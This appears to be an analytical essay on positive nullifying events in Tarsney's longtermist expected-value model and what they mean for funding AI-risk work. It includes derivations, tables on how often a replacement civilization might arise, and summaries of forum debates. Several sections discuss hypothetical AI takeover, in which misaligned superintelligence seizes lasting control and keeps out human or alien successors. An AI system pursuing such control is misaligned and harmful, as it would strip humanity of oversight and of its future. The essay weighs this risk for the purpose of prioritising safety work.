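# Positive nullifying events in Tarsney's model and the expected value of AI-risk work

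## What nullifying events are and why good ones count against an intervention

A nullifying event is a later event that erases the difference an earlier action made. The term belongs to a debate in moral philosophy about the far future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney uses it in a simple mathematical model to compare spending on the very distant future with spending on people alive now. Some nullifying events are disasters, but others are good for the world, so it is less obvious why they count against an intervention.

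Suppose a philanthropist gives $1 million for research on new pandemic diseases, and the research prevents a pandemic that would have killed everyone. Suppose also that, had humanity died out, another intelligent species would have evolved on Earth a million years later and built a civilization about as good as ours. The grant then added a million years of civilization, which is a great deal, but it added nothing after that, because a civilization would have existed by then either way. The case for work on risks from artificial intelligence often depends on the value of a very long future too, so the chance of a replacement civilization also reduces the expected value of that work. The size of the reduction depends on how likely a replacement was and how soon it would have come.

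### The epistemic challenge and lasting differences

Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on the possible effects of our actions on the far future. The argument for it starts from how large that future could be. Civilization could last about another 500 million years even if it ends when the Sun makes Earth too hot for complex life, and if our descendants settle other star systems, they will have far more resources than Earth offers.

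The epistemic challenge is the objection that we can't predict the far future well enough to improve it. Tarsney gives several reasons to take this seriously. In Philip Tetlock's research on political and economic forecasting, even well-qualified experts did little better than chance in some contexts. Accuracy also falls as the horizon gets longer, and there are few historical examples of people foreseeing the effects of their actions centuries ahead. This evidence is indirect, since Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether our influence shrinks faster with time than the stakes grow.

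To make that question tractable, Tarsney looks at one family of plans, which he calls persistent-difference strategies. The planner picks a target state of the world, S, that is better in expectation than its complement, ¬S (the condition in which S does not hold). The planner then tries to bring S about where ¬S would otherwise have held, and hopes that the difference lasts. The expected value of such a plan depends on four factors:

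1. Importance: at any given time, S is significantly better in expectation than ¬S.
2. Tractability: we can significantly raise the probability that the world is in S at some future time.
3. Persistence: once S holds, it tends to go on holding.
4. Complement persistence: once ¬S holds, it tends to go on holding too.

The fourth factor is easy to overlook, but a good state that lasts for a billion years gives little reason to act now if the world would have reached it anyway. Tarsney concentrates on the last two factors, partly because doubts about the first two also apply to ordinary charity, whereas doubts about persistence weaken only the plans that depend on it. If it is hard to change the world at all, it is hard for a public health programme too, so the comparison between near-term and long-term interventions stays roughly the same.

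Tarsney also grants longtermists the ethical assumptions that we should assign precise probabilities to outcomes, value outcomes by the total welfare in them, and choose whatever has the highest expected value. Someone who rejects any of these assumptions has other reasons to resist longtermism, which the model doesn't cover.

### Negative and positive events

The model compares two grants of $1 million each. Grant N funds public health programmes in the developing world, and Grant L funds work to reduce existential risks to human civilization, such as research on pandemics. For L, Tarsney takes the target state to be "The accessible region of the universe contains an intelligent civilization", where the accessible region is everything one could reach from Earth without travelling faster than light. Any intelligent civilization, human or not, meets this description. Whether that is the right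 target for work on AI is a separate question. The model sets t = 0 at the start of the far future, 1,000 years from now.

An exogenous nullifying event is an event after t = 0 that determines whether the world is in S, regardless of which state it started in. Negative events put the world into ¬S. Tarsney's examples are a self-destructive war, a lethal pathogen and vacuum decay (a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would destroy everything it reached). Positive events put the world into S. For example, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after all earlier ones have died out, one might evolve elsewhere in the accessible universe, or an expanding civilization might arrive from outside.

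In a 2022 critique of the paper, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry illustrate both kinds with a man who works to reduce the risk of nuclear war. In one future his work succeeds, and then a large asteroid wipes out advanced civilization. In another, humans go extinct and a different intelligent species builds a civilization on Earth. In both futures, events unrelated to his work stop it from producing any further benefit.

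By "exogenous", Tarsney means that the probability of the event is the same, from the point of view of the person choosing, whether the money goes to L or to N. The word is slightly misleading because it suggests an event from outside civilization, like the asteroid, when a self-destructive war also counts. A grant that paid for a buried library to help the next intelligent species along would break this condition, since it would change the chance of a positive event, and its value would need a separate calculation.

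The definition excludes effects that simply wear off. Friedman and colleagues imagine that the man above trained a generation of leaders to calm conflicts, and that their successors forgot the lessons. The benefit has gone even though no event has reset the world. Friedman and colleagues point out that Tarsney's way of estimating the rate of events doesn't seem to cover this.

The other is anything that happens in the first 1,000 years. Friedman and colleagues object that the model in effect assumes a thousand years of persistence, and only then allows for the possibility that it ends. This seems too strong as an objection to the model's structure. The success probability, p, is the amount by which the grant raises the probability that the world is in S at t = 0, so a proper estimate of p already allows for everything that could undo the work, or make it unnecessary, before then. Their objection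 is stronger against any particular value of p, because nobody has a good way of estimating an effect a thousand years out.

### The two equations

Tarsney has one model for a civilization that stays in the Solar System and another for one that spreads to the stars. The steady state model is the simpler of the two. A civilization at home produces a constant amount of value each year, and the value of the grant is

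EV(L) = p · vₑ · ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt

In words: take the success probability p, multiply it by vₑ, the yearly difference in value on Earth between S and ¬S, and add up the years from t = 0 to T, giving each later year less weight. T is the time after which nothing we do now makes any further difference, at the latest because life has become impossible. The rate r is the expected number of nullifying events per year, of both kinds together. (It is not quite an annual probability, but for small values the two are almost the same.)

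The cubic growth model adds the stars:

EV(L) = p · ∫₀ᵀ [vₑ + vₛ · n(s(t − tₗ))] · e^(−rt) dt

Here vₛ is the yearly difference in value per settled star, s is the speed of settlement, tₗ is the time at which settlement starts, and n(x) is the number of stars within distance x of Earth. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so at constant speed the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time. This growth slows once settlers have filled the Milky Way, because stars are much scarcer beyond it. Both equations contain the factor e^(−rt), but it reduces the total more in the second, where most of the value arrives late. For any r above zero, the exponential decline eventually outweighs the cubic growth.

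Tarsney measures the result in valons (V). One valon is 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, or 10,000 years of life in good health. He assumes grant N achieves 1 V, so L beats N if EV(L) is above 1 V.

Figures from older versions of the paper need some care because the unit, the valon, has changed. Tarsney presented the model in a talk at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in June 2019. His working paper of October 2019 already had both kinds of event and the cubic equation, but its rival grant went to cash transfers for people in extreme poverty, and a valon was only 3,000 quality-adjusted life years. That version described the worry in terms of "weak attractors", states the world doesn't stay in for long. The four factors were in place by the April 2022 version, and the journal *Synthese* published the final article on 31 May 2023.

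### Why the two rates add

The factor e^(−rt) is the chance that no nullifying event, positive or negative, has happened by time t, and so the chance that the difference between success and failure still exists. This is the right measure of what a grant adds, because anything that would have been there anyway cancels out when success is compared with failure. Economists sometimes discount the future in a similar way because a catastrophe might cut it short. Tarsney mentions the resemblance in the 2019 talk and notes that his discount covers positive events as well as negative ones, so e^(−rt) is not simply the chance that civilization survives until time t.

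Tarsney states this factor without deriving it from the two separate rates. The derivation is short, though, and it shows where the good events come in. Call the negative rate a and the positive rate b, both constant, and let x be the probability that the world is in S at time t. Worlds in S fall out of it at rate a, and worlds in ¬S enter it at rate b, so

dx/dt = −a·x + b·(1 − x) = b − (a + b)·x

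Now run this from two starting points. In one history the far future begins in S, so x starts at 1. In the other it begins in ¬S, so x starts at 0. Let D be the gap between the two values of x. On subtraction the lone b cancels, which leaves

dD/dt = −(a + b)·D, and therefore D(t) = e^(−(a + b)t)

So r = a + b. The same result follows from comparing the two histories. Only a negative event can change the state of the first, which has a civilization, and only a positive event can change the state of the second, which has none. The gap closes as soon as either history changes, so the rates of the two events add.

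The table compares two worlds 500,000 years into the far future, one without positive events and one in which they are as common as negative events. In both, negative events occur once per million years on average.

| After 500,000 years | b = 0 | b = one per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of S if the far future began in S | 60.7% | 68.4% |
| Chance of S if the far future began in ¬S | 0% | 31.6% |
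| Difference that remains | 60.7% | 36.8% |

Positive events make the world better off in both rows because a fallen civilization may get a successor. The chance of S rises from 61% to 68% after a good start and from 0% to 32% after a bad one. Because the bad start gains more, the difference between them falls from 61 to 37 percentage points. The chance that the original civilization has lasted without a break is 61% in both columns, so using survival as the discount would overstate the grant's remaining effect in the second column by about two thirds.

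A positive nullifying event is good for the world and reduces only the difference the intervention makes. A second lifeguard, for example, makes a beach safer but also makes the first one less necessary. Someone who cares about the future should hope that b is high, but still count it against an intervention when deciding where to put $1 million.

Because a and b are symmetric, perfect persistence does not make up for weak complement persistence. With b at one per million years, half of the difference made by saving a civilization would be gone after about 690,000 years, even if nothing could ever destroy that civilization and a were therefore zero.

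The effect of a given positive rate also depends on the negative rate. In the steady state model, if T is far enough away, the integral is about 1/r, and positive events remove a share b/(a + b) of the grant's value. This share is half when the two rates are equal. It is about 0.1% if negative events come once per thousand years and positive ones once per million, because a catastrophe will almost always have erased the difference long before a positive event could. Positive events therefore reduce the grant's value most in futures where civilization, once safe, stays safe.

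All of this assumes constant rates. Tarsney makes that assumption partly for simplicity and partly because he wants assumptions unfavorable to longtermism. It is fairly crude for positive events, because it implies that a new civilization is just as likely to appear in the first century after an extinction as in any later century that begins without a civilization. That might be roughly right for visitors from elsewhere, but a species that still has to evolve would need much longer.

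## Choosing the target state for AI-risk work

Tarsney's target state S is that the accessible universe contains an intelligent civilization. This suits his example of pandemic research, since a pandemic that killed everyone would leave no civilization behind. It suits AI less well, because much AI-safety work is meant to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems with aims that humans did not choose gain lasting control of the future. Something intelligent would still exist after a takeover. Whether a takeover counts as a failure, and what could later make up for it, therefore depends on how we describe S.

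The description of the target state matters even for extinction. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill use "attractor state" for a set of conditions that the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it has entered them. Human extinction is their clearest example, because the chance that humans would evolve a second time is minuscule. Extinction would therefore almost certainly end the target state for good if that state is the existence of humans, but its loss would be less permanent if the target is the existence of any civilization, because another species could build one.

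### Any intelligent civilization

Suppose a grant lowers the probability of takeover by one in a million, and 95% of takeovers would leave a working civilization of AIs. Only the other 5% count as failures under Tarsney's target state, so p is one in twenty million. The model gives every world in S the same value, so it assigns no value to preventing the takeovers that would leave such a civilization.

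In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, where many longtermists discuss their priorities, held a week of debate on a closely related question. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, asked whether the next person or grant would do more good by reducing the chance that intelligent life originating on Earth goes extinct or by improving the futures in which it survives. AIs could count as such life, and on that definition several participants thought extinction very unlikely. Matthew Barnett saw few plausible ways for all such life to die out in the next century, and thought it more useful to work on a good transition to artificial life. Owen Cotton-Barratt held that work on AI risk is almost entirely about how good the future is, even in cases where every human dies, and that literal extinction is mostly a risk from future war.

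Tremlett (2025) also hosted a written discussion that week, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. A participant posting as finm put the chance of extinction in this sense at much less than 1% this century, and struggled to think of an AI catastrophe that would leave only ruins and no surviving AIs. MacAskill gave 1% to 5% for a somewhat different event, in which a disaster this century kills humans and most other mammals, and no species capable of technology ever evolves on Earth again. These are personal guesses, and they cover one century, while p covers ten. But the argument doesn't depend heavily on the numbers, because most takeovers aren't failures if surviving AIs count as a civilization.

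Other participants rejected the definition. William Kiely ignored it when voting because, under it, a takeover that killed every human would not count as extinction. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, doubted that AI successors would matter morally. Colbourn put the chance that a misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere this century at about 90%, unless a well-enforced moratorium prevents it. Tremlett then suggested counting a takeover by AIs without moral value as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that this builds a moral judgement into the question, and asked how to classify an AI with a small amount of moral value in one of its parts.

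That objection is fair for a poll question, but a person evaluating a grant can't avoid the moral judgement, because the model needs a figure for how much better S is than ¬S. Tarsney notes that alignment research might raise both the chance that civilization survives and the average welfare of its members, while the model allows only one objective. He expects that one objective will usually account for most of the value, and suggests focusing on it. For work against takeover, that objective probably concerns the future civilization's aims rather than its existence. If existence alone were the target, a takeover could even count as an improvement if a civilization of AIs would last longer than ours.

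### A civilization with good aims

Now let S be the condition that a civilization exists whose aims make its future good. A takeover normally leads to ¬S, as do extinction and a permanent human tyranny. Preventing a takeover does not guarantee S, however, because humans might also use their control badly. If a grant lowers the probability of takeover by q, then

p = q · (gₕ − gₐ)

where gₕ is the probability that the world is in S at t = 0 if humans keep control, and gₐ is the same probability after a takeover. With q at one in a million, gₕ at 60% and gₐ at 10%, p is one in two million. These percentages are only illustrative, and the true ones are a matter of dispute. Several people in the 2025 debate doubted that gₕ is high, often because of how humans treat farmed animals and might one day treat digital minds. Tyler John, one of the guests at Tremlett's symposium, suggested recasting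 the whole debate as a choice between keeping humans in control of AI and making sure that they do good things with that control.

The positive nullifying events also change. After a takeover, humans might regain control. The AI's aims might improve, perhaps because it reflects on them or because it builds successors with different ones. Aliens might displace it, although that helps only if their aims are good. Any of these events in the first 1,000 years belongs in gₐ, and only later ones count towards r.

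Near the end of his paper, Tarsney raises the worry that civilizations might wander between good and bad political systems, economies and moral norms, so that the expected value of a large civilization is close to zero even if it lasts. He doubts this, since the good and bad periods would have to cancel almost exactly. If the target state is the existence of a civilization, wandering lowers the importance of S, but only near-perfect cancellation brings it to zero. If the target is instead good aims, each move between good and bad is a nullifying event, and when such moves are frequent, a good start soon stops mattering even without cancellation. Someone who adopts the second target therefore needs a reason to think that a civilization's aims will persist.

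### Takeover as a barrier to successors

AI may provide that reason, at least when its aims are bad. Friedman and colleagues point out that some AI failures could put the universe into a very persistent negative state. A misaligned superintelligence that seeks power would be hard to remove, so they expect events that remove it to occur at a very low rate. In Tarsney's terms, this is strong complement persistence, so the value of preventing the takeover lasts longer.

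A forum post, *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact the the relative importance*, extends the argument to alien civilizations that could replace ours. After a pandemic or a nanotechnology disaster, aliens could eventually settle the region that our descendants would have used, but a rogue AI would probably want those resources for itself. The post's example is a universe with one advanced civilization per hundred galaxies, each able to reach its neighbors' territory. If a pandemic ends the civilization on Earth, a neighbor can move into the empty hundred galaxies and perhaps do something valuable there, whereas an AI from Earth that takes them first is unlikely to let the neighbor in. The same reasoning applies on Earth, where a newly evolved species would have to build its civilization under the control of an AI that had already defeated ours.

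The rate of positive nullifying events depends on how the world came to be in ¬S. Someone evaluating a pandemic grant needs the rate that would follow a pandemic, while someone evaluating an AI-safety grant needs the rate that would follow a takeover. Anyone who uses one rate for all existential risks will probably undervalue AI work compared with pandemic work. How much they undervalue it depends on how common successors are.

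One commenter on the post accepts the reasoning for the classic scenario, in which a single superintelligent agent kills everyone and expands into space, but adds that aliens might still overpower the AI or trade with it. The commenter's main objection is that AI catastrophes could take many other forms, and it is hard to tell whether some of these would obstruct aliens at all. They would not assign more than 90% probability to any one feature of the world after an AI catastrophe. Another commenter expects that notably fewer AIs would conquer space than would be able to end human civilization.

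These replies make the low positive rate less certain, but they don't make takeover look more reversible than extinction. An AI that stayed on Earth would leave the rest of space open to aliens, as a pandemic would, and it might still prevent a new species from building a civilization here. A takeover would be more reversible than extinction if humans survived it in large numbers and the AI's control was weak. But a loss of control that humans could reverse in a few centuries barely counts as a takeover under the definition used here, and the reversal would come before t = 0 anyway.

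The argument also assumes that whoever settles a region first can hold it. If attackers usually win in space, aliens could push out an AI, which would raise the positive rate. They could just as well push out a good civilization descended from ours, which would raise the negative rate if their aims were bad. Either way, the value of the grant would fade sooner.

### A better institution or set of values

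S could also be something narrower, such as a particular constitution, legal rights for digital minds, or wider moral concern for animals. Tarsney expects r to be higher for targets like these than for survival, because people can undo a reform fairly easily, which raises the negative rate, and may achieve it later if it fails now, which raises the positive rate. He offers this as an intuition and estimates neither rate.

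In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, Michael Aird, posting as MichaelA (2021), took it as a reason to give somewhat less priority to preventing the lock-in of a bad government or bad values, meaning that they become practically permanent. Jack Malde replied that lock-in implies persistence by definition, and quoted Greaves and MacAskill on how a world government might last indefinitely. It would have no rival states, surveillance could prevent revolts, and leaders who controlled AI police and armies would not need to fear a military coup. Aird answered that his update was about probabilities, since a state that looks like a lock-in may well turn out not to be one. Malde still wanted concrete reasons to think that institutional change wouldn't last. Malde seems right on this point, because how easily a reform can be undone depends on who would be able to undo it, and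 AI could change that a great deal.

Aird also distinguished between reform as a means and reform as an end, which matters for AI governance. If a treaty prevents a takeover and then lapses after a century, the relevant persistence is that of the future it protected, so the high r for institutions doesn't apply. The high r applies when the reform itself is the lasting difference the planner wants to make.

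The philosopher Andreas Mogensen returned to the question in Tremlett's symposium. He thought efforts to improve values and institutions were far more likely to wash out than efforts to prevent extinction, unless some lock-in event preserves their effects, and asked whether the case for such work depends on expecting one soon. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction and named two ways it could happen. Institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can) might become permanent, possibly under rulers whom the technology keeps alive, or star systems might prove easier to defend than to attack. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, but neither gave a detailed argument for his ranking.

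MacAskill added that most of the long-term effect of today's choices would come through their influence on a later lock-in, with digital rights and space governance as plausible examples. A reform then needs to survive only until the lock-in. Suppose a law on digital minds raises the probability of good treatment, and events that repeal it, or would have introduced it anyway, come at a combined rate of 2% per year. If institutions lock in after 50 years, about 37% of the initial difference is left. After that, the difference shrinks at the much lower rate that applies to locked-in institutions. Since the first 50 years come before t = 0, the 2% rate reduces p, and r describes only what comes after. Tarsney's intuition is therefore strongest if no lock-in occurs for thousands of years.

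Small improvements to an AI's aims raise a similar question. Friedman and colleagues suggest that alignment may be a spectrum, in which case a marginally better aligned AI is valuable in itself and researchers needn't rely on a tiny chance of complete success. This is an advantage over an all-or-nothing target, but it doesn't show that the improvement lasts. A slightly better measure of what people want could persist for as long as the AI does, or the next version could replace it within a year.

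### Work that others would do anyway

The most common mistake in applying the model to AI is to treat other people's safety work as a positive nullifying event. If other researchers would soon have found the safety technique that a grant funded, the grant achieves less, but that reduction belongs in p, which already accounts for everything others would do in the next 1,000 years.

Choosing the wrong target state can change the expected gain enormously. Suppose a grant pays for an alignment technique that AI research agents would otherwise have found two years later. Going without the technique for the next twenty years would raise the probability of takeover by one in a thousand, with the extra risk spread evenly over that period. The grant makes a difference only if the takeover would have come during the two-year gap, so p is one in ten thousand. With r at one per million years in the steady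 state model, the expected gain is 100 years of civilization. If someone instead keeps p at one in a thousand and models the agents as a positive nullifying event that arrives every two years on average, the expected gain falls to two thousandths of a year, or less than a day.

The second calculation goes wrong because a positive nullifying event has to move the world from ¬S to S. An alignment technique discovered after a takeover doesn't do that unless someone can still use it. Institutional targets are different, since a late reform does bring about S. If campaigners would have won the same reform 300 years later, the world is in S at t = 0 either way, and p is zero. The 300 years of earlier benefit may be valuable, but the model only includes value from year 1,000 onward.

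How much p falls also depends on the target. MacAskill argued in the symposium that demand for preventing extinction is large and mostly latent. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, which implies that Americans together would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. He doesn't expect spending on that scale, but he expects more effort as the dangers become clearer. Christopher Clay and Tremlett doubted that a figure designed for much smaller decisions could support this conclusion. If MacAskill is broadly right, others will eventually do much of the work against extinction. He thinks hardly anyone will try to make a future under misaligned AI somewhat better, so a grant for that purpose would duplicate less of other people's work.

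Friedman and colleagues argue that p for AI may be higher than Tarsney's example implies. Tarsney starts by assuming that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its resources to the task. Since many forecasters expect artificial general intelligence this century, Friedman and colleagues think the figure for AI is probably above one percentage point. That seems plausible for humanity's whole effort, but we can infer less from it about the effect of one more grant, because a close, visible danger also attracts other funders.

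### When success changes later risks

Friedman and colleagues also claim that a civilization with aligned superintelligent AI would probably suffer fewer extinction events, so success would lower r and raise the value of the work. They give no further argument. Tarsney's discussion offers a reason for caution: most of the existential risks that worry us today were unimaginable a century ago, and greater capabilities may bring new ones. If the claim is true, it breaks the model's exogeneity assumption, because the chance of later nullifying events would depend on the grant.

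For example, suppose civilization will survive the next 1,000 years with or without the grant. After that, catastrophes occur once per million years if aligned AI protects it and once per 10,000 years otherwise. The grant raises the probability of aligned AI by one in a million. If the target state is the existence of a civilization, p is zero and the model gives the grant no value. But ignoring positive events, the protected civilization lasts 990,000 years longer on average, so the grant adds about one year of civilization in expectation, which is a lot for $1 million. Entering a lower r would not capture this value, because the model would still multiply the result by zero.

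The problem may be smaller when the target is good aims. If nearly every good future depends on aligned AI, a low negative rate is the right estimate for worlds in S. Otherwise, the evaluator can take the negative rate from worlds where the grant succeeds and the positive rate from worlds where it fails. For AI-safety work, both rates may be low, since aligned AI could protect the good outcome and misaligned AI could entrench the bad one.

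Adding these two rates gives only an approximation. In Tarsney's model, the first nullifying event makes the two histories equivalent from then on, but here they can stay different. If a pandemic ends the good civilization after a million years, it leaves room for a successor, while in the other history the AI that took over may still be keeping successors out.

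## Estimating how often another civilization would replace humanity

Tarsney assumes that replacements for human civilization arise no more than once per million years on average, which he calls a safe assumption but doesn't derive. The figure covers both new intelligent species on Earth and civilizations from elsewhere. The evidence on both mostly concerns a world where humanity has died out and nothing has replaced it. The rate would probably be lower after an AI takeover because the AI could keep successors out, so these estimates are closer to upper limits for AI-risk work.

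The ceiling also applies only if no humans are left. If a catastrophe destroyed civilization but left scattered survivors, their descendants might rebuild it in something like 10,000 years, roughly the time from the first farms to the first factories. A rate of one per 10,000 years is a hundred times Tarsney's ceiling. He avoids this problem by treating the target state at t = 0 as roughly equivalent to humanity's survival.

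### A new species on Earth

In a comment on *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Vasco Grilo objects that Greaves and MacAskill, who treat human extinction as permanent, seem to overlook other intelligent species that could evolve on Earth. He estimates how long one would take to evolve after a repeat of the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago.

Grilo assumes that a new intelligent species would take 66 million years to evolve on average if nothing interrupted it, and that catastrophes of this size also come 66 million years apart on average. The new species and the next catastrophe are therefore equally likely to come first, so he doubles the expected wait to 132 million years. He also assumes the wait follows an exponential distribution, which means a constant yearly rate, as in Tarsney's model. On these assumptions, the chance that no successor appears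 in the next billion years is 0.0513%.

The doubling looks like a mistake. Under an exponential distribution, the expected remaining wait is always 66 million years, so evolution makes no progress that a catastrophe could undo. Counting rounds gives the same answer. On average, either the species or a catastrophe arrives after 33 million years, and it takes an average of two such rounds to get the species, which makes 66 million years. The wait would be longer under a different, non-exponential model in which evolution had to build up gradually and each catastrophe sent it back to the start. If evolution needed exactly 66 million uninterrupted years, for example, the expected wait would be about 113 million years.

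The wait could be much shorter if the catastrophe spared chimpanzees. Their lineage split from ours roughly 5.5 million years ago, so one might take that as the average time from a chimpanzee-like animal to a civilization. The table converts each wait into a yearly rate and shows the chance that no successor appears within 500 million years, Tarsney's cautious estimate of how long Earth will stay habitable.

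| Assumption | Mean wait | Rate per year | Chance of no successor in 500 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass extinction, Grilo's figure | 132 million years | 7.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3% |
| Mass extinction, without the doubling | 66 million years | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.05% |
| Chimpanzees survive | 5.5 million years | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | practically zero |
| Tarsney's ceiling | 1 million years | 10⁻⁶ | practically zero |

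All of these estimates are below the ceiling. They differ by a factor of 24, mainly because they assume that different animals survive. Harling (2020), in *X-risks to all life v. to humans*, argues more generally that an existential catastrophe's effect on other species matters because it changes the chance that intelligent life evolves again. A pathogen that infects only humans would leave the other apes alive, whereas an asteroid impact might leave no large land animals. On the figures in the table, the difference made by preventing the pathogen would halve in about 4 million years, and the difference made by preventing the impact would halve in about 46 million.

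### Whether the human step was improbable

These waiting times all come from a single case of intelligence evolving, our own. Tarsney notes that observer selection effects may distort this evidence. On a planet where intelligence never evolved, nobody would be there to estimate the wait, so we could exist even if the step from ordinary mammals to humans was extremely unlikely.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* assumes that some evolutionary steps can be attempted repeatedly, with a constant chance of success per unit of time. A step is "hard" if the expected time to complete it is much longer than the planet stays habitable. Most planets never complete a hard step, but those that do are about equally likely to complete it at any point in the available time. The timing of a success is therefore little evidence of how hard the step was.

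If the step to human intelligence takes 100 billion years on average, the chance of another success in the next 500 million years is about 0.5%, and the rate is 10⁻¹¹ per year, far below every figure in the table. Our own timing is only weak evidence against such a long average. Suppose the available window runs from the last mass extinction to 500 million years from now. Given that a success occurs in that window, success after 66 million years is only about three times as likely under the easy hypothesis (a mean of 66 million years) as under the hard one (a mean of 100 billion years). That difference should not overturn a strong prior belief in either hypothesis.

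The 5.5 million years since humans and chimpanzees split is weaker evidence for an easy step than such a short time makes it seem. Any species that builds a civilization will have a closest living relative, and the date of their split depends largely on which branches of the family happened to survive. The chimpanzee lineage has also had those 5.5 million years and hasn't built a civilization.

There are still good reasons to think a second civilization would arise more easily than the first. Tarsney points out that a new species on Earth wouldn't have to repeat early steps such as the origin of life. After a pandemic that killed only humans, it would also inherit complex cells and large brains. This makes another civilization much more likely on Earth than one would be on an average planet, but the step from large brains to civilization could still be the hard one.

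Even if the average wait is right, the exponential assumption also overstates the chance of an early successor if a successor requires several steps in sequence. Suppose the 66 million years consist of three steps that take 22 million years each on average. The chance of a successor in the first million years is then about 0.0015%, while an exponential wait with the same mean gives 1.5%, about a thousand times more. A constant rate therefore erases too much of the difference in the early years. This matters less for the total in futures that last for hundreds of millions of years.

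A new species would also have to build a civilization, and then perhaps industrialize. Humanity has already used much of the coal and metal ore that was easiest to reach. Some fossil fuels would form again over tens of millions of years, but a species that arrived sooner might find industry harder to start than we did. A farming civilization counts as a replacement under Tarsney's target state, though it can't settle other stars.

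Preventing human extinction remains very valuable even if another civilization would probably replace humanity. If there is a 90% chance that a successor appears promptly and a 10% chance that none ever does, preventing extinction has at least a tenth of the value it would have if no successor were possible. That tenfold reduction is small compared with the uncertainty about the size of the future. The expected loss from extinction would be negligible only if a successor were almost certain, and we can't justify that much confidence from a single known case of human-level intelligence.

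### Civilizations from elsewhere

The uncertainty about aliens is far greater. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. Tarsney cites a 2018 analysis of the equation by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, and reports that plausible estimates of how often civilizations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude. Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in our galaxy at 52%, and in the observable universe at 38%.

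Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, argue that the second figure is much too high. A theory that predicts far fewer than one civilization in the observable universe makes our own existence very surprising, so they exclude any theory that gives less than a 5% chance of at least one civilization, which means any theory that predicts fewer than 0.051 on average. In their reconstruction of the 2018 analysis, this lowers the share of parameter values that predict less than one civilization from 26% to 2.4% for the observable universe, but only from 48% to 32% for our galaxy.

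This would be a good argument if the observable universe were all there is. But the universe is probably much larger and may be infinite, in which case civilizations arise somewhere even if they are extremely rare, and each is at the center of its own observable region. Baak and Snoek reject this kind of reply because they hold that we should judge a theory by how probable it made life on Earth before life began. Their result depends on this disputed position about how to reason from one's own existence.

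Even if they are right, the result barely constrains the rate of replacement. The region we can affect has only about 4.5% of the observable universe's volume, so an average of one civilization in the observable universe means about 0.045 in that region. The rate at which new civilizations appear also depends on how long each one lasts, which the inputs put anywhere from 100 to 10 billion years. Many of these civilizations might never leave their own planets.

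The Center on Long-Term Risk addresses the more relevant question of how common expanding civilizations are. Its answer depends mainly on how we reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, we reason as if we were chosen at random from all possible observers, which favors theories with many observers like us. The self-sampling assumption removes this advantage because we reason as if we were chosen only from the observers who actually exist.

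Another approach uses decision theory. If the universe is large enough, it contains many exact copies of each of us, who all make the same decisions. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what it would be evidence for, so it can count the copies' effects along with one's own. A total utilitarian who reasons this way should give more weight to worlds with more copies, which tend to be worlds where civilizations are common. The table gives the weight on humanity being alone in the observable universe, with ranges covering three sets of starting assumptions about how hard it is for civilizations to evolve.

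| Way of reasoning | Weight on being alone |
|---|---|
| Self-indication assumption | under 0.1% |
| Counting copies, total utilitarianism | 0.2% |
| Counting copies, average utilitarianism | 70% to 94% |
| Self-sampling assumption | 64% to 95% |

For someone who counts copies, these figures are betting odds rather than probabilities. Under causal decision theory, only an action's own effects matter, so its followers have no reason to multiply the stakes by the number of copies. Unless they accept the self-indication assumption for other reasons, they should give far more weight to an empty universe. Tarsney's assumption of total utilitarianism rules out the third row, but his model doesn't determine which of the other rows to use.

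Alien civilizations can be common and still take a very long time to reach Earth. In the simulated world that best fits our observations, light from an expanding civilization has about a one in twenty million chance of reaching Earth in the next century, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year. That is about a thirtieth of the rate for a new species after a mass extinction, and settlers would arrive later than their light. In another simulated world, of the kind a total utilitarian who counts copies should bet on, the median wait for the light is 20 billion years. A new species on Earth is therefore the more important source of replacements for value realized near Earth in the first few hundred million years, unless the human step was very hard.

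Over longer periods, aliens raise a problem for Tarsney's target state, S. If any other civilization exists in the accessible universe, S holds whether or not humanity survives, so p is zero. Yet our extinction would leave our galaxy empty for a very long time. An evaluator who takes aliens seriously needs to estimate how much of the space that humanity would settle would otherwise go to another civilization.

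### What a late start costs

In Tarsney's equations, a positive nullifying event removes the whole difference at once. This is reasonable in the steady state model, where yearly value doesn't depend on a civilization's age. In the cubic growth model, it amounts to assuming that the new civilization has already settled every star that humanity would have settled by then, although it has only just started.

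Tarsney doesn't calculate how many fewer stars a successor would settle by starting late, but his star counts make the calculation possible. Suppose humanity would have begun settling space in year 0 and a successor begins a million years later, with both expanding at a tenth of the speed of light. If stars were spread evenly, the successor would have 27% fewer of them in year 10 million, since (9/10)³ is about 0.73. The result is considerably different in Tarsney's model, where stars are denser in the Milky Way than in the space around it.

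| Year | Fewer stars, even density | Fewer stars, Tarsney's densities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 88% | 54% |
| 10 million | 27% | 0.2% |
| 100 million | 3% | 2.5% |

At Tarsney's star densities, settlers fill the Milky Way in about 1.3 million years. By year 10 million, either civilization would have filled it and found few stars beyond it, so the successor would have settled almost as many stars as humanity would have. But the successor starts later and never recovers the missed time, so by then it would have had about 11% fewer star-years (one star settled for one year).

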